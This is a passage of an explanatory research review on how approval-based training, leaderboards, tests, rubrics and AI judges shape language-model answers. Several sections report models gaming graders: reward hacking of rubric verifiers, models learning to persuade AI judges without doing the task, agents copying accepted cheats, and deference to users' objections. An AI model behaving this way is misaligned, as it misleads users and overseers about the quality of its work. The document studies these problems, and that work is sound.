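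This means the behaviour arises after the base model is trained, but not necessarily during preference training. Some of the versions with further training had learned only from example answers, so comparisons between answers can't be the sole cause. Preferences could still have had an indirect influence. OpenAI says its example answers come partly from existing models, and a model that copies a preference-trained assistant could pick up its habits. Base models also aren't built for conversation, which may partly explain why they seldom give way in one.

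Yao and colleagues also measured how firmly each model held its answer before the objection. When the user named an alternative, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This looks more like deference, since a person weighing new evidence would change their mind more readily when unsure.

### What public leaderboards reward

Like ChatGPT users, visitors to Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) vote on answers to their own questions, but they see two answers side by side. The site ranks models by these votes, and a high ranking is good publicity for a developer.

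In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, that differed from the one it had released to the public. Meta said it had optimised this experimental version for "conversationality". LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025). The site released more than 2,000 of the model's matchups, in which it consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AINews reported that when LMArena tested the public version, it did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

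This case is more informative than most because it involves two versions of one model. It suggests that tuning a model for votes can raise it many places in a ranking. But nobody compared the accuracy of the two versions, so the case doesn't show that the tuning made answers less correct.

The dispute widened when the paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the site before the release. In a post on the paper, Willison called the practice a classic example of gaming a leaderboard. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. In *Our response*, Arena disputes several of the paper's claims and says that this bias vanishes rapidly as new votes arrive. That is true of the bias due to chance, but if voters really like some variants more than others,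 picking the winner selects for popularity, and new votes will tend to favor the same variant.

The site's operators had already tried to separate style from content in 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry model. For length alone, the log-odds that answer A beats answer B become

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = (s_A - s_B) + \gamma\,\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

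where s is each model's score, ℓ is the length of its answer and γ is the estimated effect of length. Dividing by the total length means that 40 words against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists. Length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Scale AI's rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), makes similar corrections and adjusts for loading time as well.

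Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an AI model to label the tone of each answer and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them. After Arena adjusted its ranking for tone, emojis and formatting, Grok 3 and Meta's experimental Llama 4 fell and Claude 3.7 rose.

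All these corrections are based on observed votes, so they may remove some real quality along with the style. For example, an answer may be longer because it shows its reasoning. The corrections also don't measure whether the winning answers were true.

Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, reviewed 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One of those votes went to an answer with the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. But the company has a commercial interest in the result, and its disagreement with a vote doesn't necessarily mean the vote was wrong, since many requests on the site have no single right answer.

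In July 2026, Arena published its own, much larger check, a ranking that takes account of factual accuracy and is based on about 170,000 contests. Its system extracted more than two million claims that could be checked on the web, and AI agents searched for evidence on each one. In the main text contests, about 87% of claims were true. Answers in those contests averaged five claims, so if errors were spread at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster, which would make the actual share of answers with an error lower.

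Models that voters liked more were only slightly more accurate. Most of the top-ranked models fell in rank when accuracy counted for more, but this would happen with any two weakly related measures, because the leaders on one seldom lead on the other. The trends over time are more informative. Nearly every developer's models became more popular with voters, but only OpenAI's also improved steadily in accuracy. Google's and Anthropic's models stayed about as accurate over the previous year.

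The gap version of the claim predicts that approval will rise while accuracy stays flat, and OpenAI's record shows that this is avoidable. Neither trend isolates the effect of preference training, because these companies train on many kinds of reward and a newer model may have become more useful in ways that fact-checking doesn't capture. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* also warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people. For example, an answer can lose marks for a wrong date that didn't matter to the person asking.

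### Do models stop at good enough?

This section has so far covered what a model is rewarded for saying. The version of the claim closest to Simon's is about how soon a model stops working on an answer.

This is easier to study in models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. The forced answers show when the model settled on its final answer. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems with numerical answers, writing a search query and choosing a software tool.

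The four-billion-parameter model changed its answer during reasoning in only 32% of cases, averaged over all the datasets. In the rest, it ended with the answer it would have given without any reasoning. It hardly ever changed its choice of tool. After its last change of answer, it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

A satisficer would have stopped once it had an acceptable answer, just as Simon's house seller stops listening to offers after accepting one, but this model kept writing long after its answer had settled. Its early decision does resemble satisficing in one way, because it usually kept the first option it produced. But this would count as satisficing only if the model had neglected better answers it could have found, and an unchanged answer may have been right from the start.

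The extra tokens were not necessarily wasted, because the last change of answer can be identified only in hindsight. Partway through a problem, there is no way to be sure that the next check will find nothing. Datta and colleagues tested how much the later reasoning helped by cutting it short once the answer seemed stable. This saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%. If that means two percentage points, the extra reasoning produced one more correct answer for every 50 questions and used about 25,000 tokens to do so. That gain is too small to justify the tokens for trivia questions, but it easily justifies them for drug doses. Stopping early could be a sensible way to save tokens, but the researchers imposed the cutoff, so the test doesn't show where the model would stop on its own.

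Ma and Liu (2025) found more direct evidence of unfinished work in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models requests with explicit requirements. GPT-4o missed two of five topics in a question about quantum mechanics, listed five of eight requested items, and wrote 326 words of a 1,000-word essay. When told to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible, GPT-4o wrote 988 words, and a DeepSeek model went from 130 words to 712.

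The essay meets one of the tests for satisficing, since the model stopped short and did better when asked for more. But the evidence is weak because there were only three prompts, the model also chose words more randomly on the second attempt, and a longer essay isn't necessarily better. The extra instruction also didn't always produce more text, as GPT-4o's list shrank from 299 words to 269.

Preference training is also unlikely to have directly caused the short essay, because voters on Arena reward length, and a model trained on choices like theirs should write too much. A developer's penalty on long answers or difficulty following several instructions at once could explain the result better. Ma and Liu cite earlier work in which the chance of satisfying every instruction fell roughly exponentially as instructions were added. A model that followed each of ten independent instructions 90%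 of the time would satisfy all ten only about 35% of the time, even if it aimed to satisfy every one.

Ma and Liu also tested whether a model could have given a better answer than it did. They compared the probability it assigned to its own solution of a puzzle about two trains with the probability it assigned to a correct solution written by the researchers. A higher probability for the researchers' solution would have suggested that it could, but they found little sign of this. The test used a single puzzle, and if the model had already solved it, there was no better answer to find. The test also measured only which solution the model assigned a higher probability, so it could miss satisficing in which a model stops searching before it reaches a better answer.

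Failure at demanding work raises the same difficulty, because a model may fall short by stopping early or because it could do no better. In Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. If a model's work improved on a second request, an evaluator could vary the price of extra computing time to find out why the model had stopped. A model that was economising should work longer when computing time was cheap or mistakes mattered more, while one with a fixed standard would stop at the same point whatever the price.

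## Models graded by tests, rubrics and other models

If training on human approval makes models aim for acceptable answers rather than correct ones, models trained with a different grader should behave differently. The most obvious alternative is a verifiable reward, given by a program that checks the answer. Training on such rewards has driven much of the recent progress in models' mathematics and programming.

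### How training on verifiable rewards works

The developer collects problems that a program can mark, such as competition mathematics with known results. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in an agreed place. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reward for mathematics as 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The program ignores the reasoning, so a muddled explanation does not lower the reward, as when Wen's team trained on true correctness. An honest "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, which creates the incentive to guess described earlier.

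Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. In one common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Attempts with a positive A become more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing more from the problem. Correct solutions count the same whether they are elegant or clumsy, as on Simon's two-valued scale.

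In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning on actual success at scale in an open domain, and asked how anyone could objectively reward a summary or a joke (quoted in Willison, 2024). He called the reward model used in RLHF "just a vibe check" that favours whatever raters statistically seem to like, and said developers could not run RLHF for long before the model learned to game the reward model.

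By December 2025, Karpathy was calling verifiable rewards a major new stage of training, in a review that Willison (2025) quotes. Models trained this way on mathematics and code had learned to break problems into intermediate steps. Summaries and jokes have been harder to reward.

### Hard problems with checkable answers

AI agents solved several important open problems in mathematics in 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two that have computer-checked proofs. One is the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The other is a conjecture about percolation, the study of how large connected clusters form in random networks. A proof checker tests every logical step, so it rejects a persuasive argument that has a gap.

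Chandra and colleagues tested models on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems supplied by experts. A leading specialist could typically solve each one in a day or less, and the answers were mostly numbers that nobody could guess. With web search and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The one problem Astra failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the intended solution involved some play on the wording. No other model solved it either.

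The researchers had at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions and saw that Astra's answers were right. These answers were correct but unacceptable to the grader, the reverse of what the satisficing claim predicts. But Astra could not see the experts' solutions, so it wasn't choosing truth over approval.

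These results show that preference-trained models can still solve hard problems, but they don't rule out harm from preference training, because current models learn from a mixture of rewards. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still use large amounts of RLHF. Training on answers that can be checked may have outweighed some damage from the preference stage, or the damage may be confined to questions whose answers can't be checked. To find out, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the preference stage and compare the two versions on the same problems.

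### A test is also a threshold

Code can pass its tests and still be unwanted by the maintainers who decide which changes go into a project. The research group METR (2026) measured this gap using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problems reported in open-source Python projects. METR recruited four maintainers of such projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

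Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. To estimate that inconsistency, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR counted 68% as a full score. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

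The tests missed clear errors in some of the rejected changes, which broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The style objections are harder to interpret, because a maintainer's decision is also a form of approval, and these maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted.

The models never saw the tests, so they could not have aimed at them directly, though earlier training on similar tests might have taught them that passing is enough. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. If so, the models could have done better work but stopped short, as a satisficer would. The study can't confirm this, because METR gave the models only one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors can revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude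 Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Later models still have trouble with requirements that nobody has written down. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and marking criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, while one that passes them all earns a weighted score on the remaining criteria. Much like SITAlign, the scheme combines a threshold with a reward for going beyond it.

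At its launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Both had scored about 54% on the previous version, which required less thorough work. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has some interest in showing where rival models fall short. The scores are weighted averages, so 45.5% does not mean that a maintainer would accept 45.5% of the changes.

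The thoroughness criteria come closest to a test for satisficing. In one kind of task, the request describes a bug in one part of the code, and the same bug exists in a related part. Fixing only the described bug satisfies the literal request but leaves the program broken. A model that did this may have stopped once the request looked satisfied, or it may have searched and missed the second bug. We can't tell which from the score alone, but we might from a record of which files the model opened.

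Tests can also set the threshold in the wrong place. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks its o3 model did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details and rejected many changes that worked. In one such case, the tests called for a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had left out.

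The faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that models could sometimes meet an unreasonable requirement from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task had not stated, which the model apparently remembered from the software's release notes. The test rewarded knowing what the grader checked for, which a correct solution did not require.

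That audit was unlikely to find tests that were too easy, because OpenAI had chosen tasks that o3 often failed. OpenAI's later audit of a replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, found both kinds of fault. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps a third of them or more.

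Using tests like these for training would reward incomplete work in some cases and guesses about hidden requirements in others. Agents can also learn from each other which cheats a test will accept. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that they cheat more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

### Scoring with a written rubric

Medical advice and scientific explanations rarely have a single answer that a program can match. For these, some developers write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer to a particular question should contain. An AI model called the verifier decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If g is 1 for a criterion the answer meets and 0 for one it doesn't, and w is the weight of the criterion, the reward is

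$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric for a question about two medicines gives 5 points for naming the interaction, 3 for describing the symptoms and 2 for advising the patient to see a doctor. An answer that names the interaction and advises seeing a doctor scores 7 out of 10. Adding a false statement about dosage doesn't lower the score, because no criterion covers dosage.

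Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what models learn from such rewards. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models then checked the verifier's decisions. The researchers counted how often all three disagreed with the verifier about criteria it had newly marked as met.

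With the weak verifier, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or discussed the right subject without making the required claim.

The second problem lay in the rubrics, and a better verifier did not solve it. On the medical questions, the three checkers compared the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong verifier. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but less accurate (−0.85),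 less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics said too little about what to avoid. Criteria that reward an answer for including something accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Listing every false claim an answer might add is much harder than listing the facts it should mention. As training went on, the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not rebalance the rubrics to see whether accuracy recovered. They also ran each training set-up only once, and AI models made all the quality judgements.

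The experiment also suggests that models could learn to add routine caveats even without a human preference for caution. A rubric for a medical question may give points for a disclaimer, and a model can earn them by adding the same disclaimer to every answer. A rubric amounts to a list of small pass-or-fail tests, so a model can score very well by barely passing each one.

### AI judges

An AI judge can also give an answer a single overall score, which is cheaper than paying people and does not require a separate rubric for each question. Judges that write out their reasoning before scoring generally agree more closely with stronger judges, so they seem well suited to training.

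Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared the two types. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality, as Gao's team had used a large reward model. GPT-OSS-120B scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges, some with reasoning and some without, to imitate its scores. They then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges, and used GPT-OSS-120B to score those models' answers.

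Models trained against the plain judges followed the pattern Gao's team had found. Their scores from the training judge kept rising while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B began to fall. Models trained against the reasoning judges earned very high scores from both the training judge and GPT-OSS-120B. The two types of judge had agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost equally well on a fixed set of answers, so a developer comparing them that way would not have foreseen the difference.

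When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that the models had learned to persuade the judge that an answer was good without doing what the user had asked. The same tactic worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model used it to win about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and so ranked above several much stronger models.

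A person who had asked for a story would probably have rejected these answers at once. Replacing human raters with AI judges can therefore widen the gap between approval and quality, because AI judges have weaknesses that people don't. Using a stronger judge did not prevent this, because the model found a weakness that the stronger judge shared. The judges' instructions already included a rule against answers designed to win high scores.

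Researchers usually discover such weaknesses only after a model has exploited them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment in which they plant a known bias in the judge. They can then identify when a model starts exploiting the bias and compare how easily models discover different biases, but they can't detect biases that nobody has thought to plant.

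### Helping raters find errors

Developers can also keep human raters and make checking easier for them. A critic model that points to likely errors should help if raters miss errors because finding them takes too long, but it should make little difference if they prefer flattering answers they know to be wrong.

One form of help is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested it on factual claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had firm views. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI lowered it by 1.3%. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors, so the rater doesn't have to find them alone, as they would with a single AI.

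After a debate, human judges were 70.1% accurate, while AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of particular kinds of people were 78.5% accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges in one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

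The human gains suggest that raters can avoid at least some errors, which supports the idea that they stop checking too soon or lack a fact that someone could give them. The gains don't show which explanation is right, because a debate both saves effort and supplies information. A study could separate the two by giving one group the debate and another group the same facts in no particular order, with plenty of time and a bonus for accuracy.

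AI help can also mislead raters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, but critics sometimes invent problems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help people judge a system they know is usually, but not always, right. Trusting such a system is usually the correct decision, so a rater has little reason to check the occasional wrong answer.

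Better judgements also have to lead to better models, as they did when Kenton's team gave an AI judge a critic. The studies with human judges measured the judges' accuracy but did not train a model on their decisions.

### Do the gains carry over to advice, writing and judgement?

Verifiable rewards would matter much more if a model that learned to be right about mathematics also became more reliable on questions nobody can check. Yin's team tested how far training in one area helps in others. They trained copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,000 prompts each, with the same training method, and varied only the prompts and the reward. The reward was either a check of the final answer or the score of a reward model trained on preferences, which never saw an answer key. The scores below are percentages:

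| Prompts and reward | School and competition maths (MATH500) | Harder competition maths (AIME) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

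Training on chat with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with an answer key. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that approval and correctness must diverge. Training with the answer key did better mainly on the hardest mathematics and on a second programming test, where it led by about five points.

One objection is that the base model may already have had these abilities, and that almost any training would have brought them out. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved substantially even with spurious rewards. Yin and colleagues found that their trained models made fewer reasoning errors, so the gains did not come merely from tidier formatting. On the harder competition problems, the models trained on checked answers or on chat were also more likely than the base model to find a solution at least once in 32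 attempts. This result makes the objection less convincing, but the study did not test it directly by training a model with a meaningless reward.

The training was also short, and may have ended before accuracy could fall as it did late in training for Kenton's team. The result therefore shows only that preference rewards can improve correctness under moderate optimization pressure.

The benefits were less even in the other direction. Training on mathematics with checked answers improved conversation, probably in part because the base model was so bad at it, but the scores levelled off far below those of the model trained on chat. Another model trained on 46 times as many prompts, with checked answers in many subjects, did no better at conversation, so more checkable questions do not seem to be enough to close the gap.

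However, another AI model judged the conversations, and it may have rewarded the same features as the reward model. The gap on Arena-Hard remained after a correction for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8), but it could still reflect tone or agreement with the user. Nobody checked whether the higher-scoring model gave sounder advice. The model trained on mathematics might have scored lower only because its answers were blunt.

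Writing has no answer key, even in principle. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) observes that models optimised without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, and tries to provide such a check with a reward that learns to recognise expert writing. This reward is still a learned proxy for quality, so it could fail in the same ways as other reward models.

In research, choosing which question to ask is often the hardest judgement. Chandra and colleagues chose "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known methods, for their agents. The agents solved nearly all of them but, in the researchers' experience, were poor at dropping a problem that proved too hard and finding a simpler one that was equally interesting. When asked to propose new problems, the agents dwelt on details that a physicist might find dull. The researchers had no measurements to support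 these observations and acknowledged that others' experiences might differ. A physicist could reject such a proposal even if it contained no errors, so training a model only on correctness would not teach it to make better ones.
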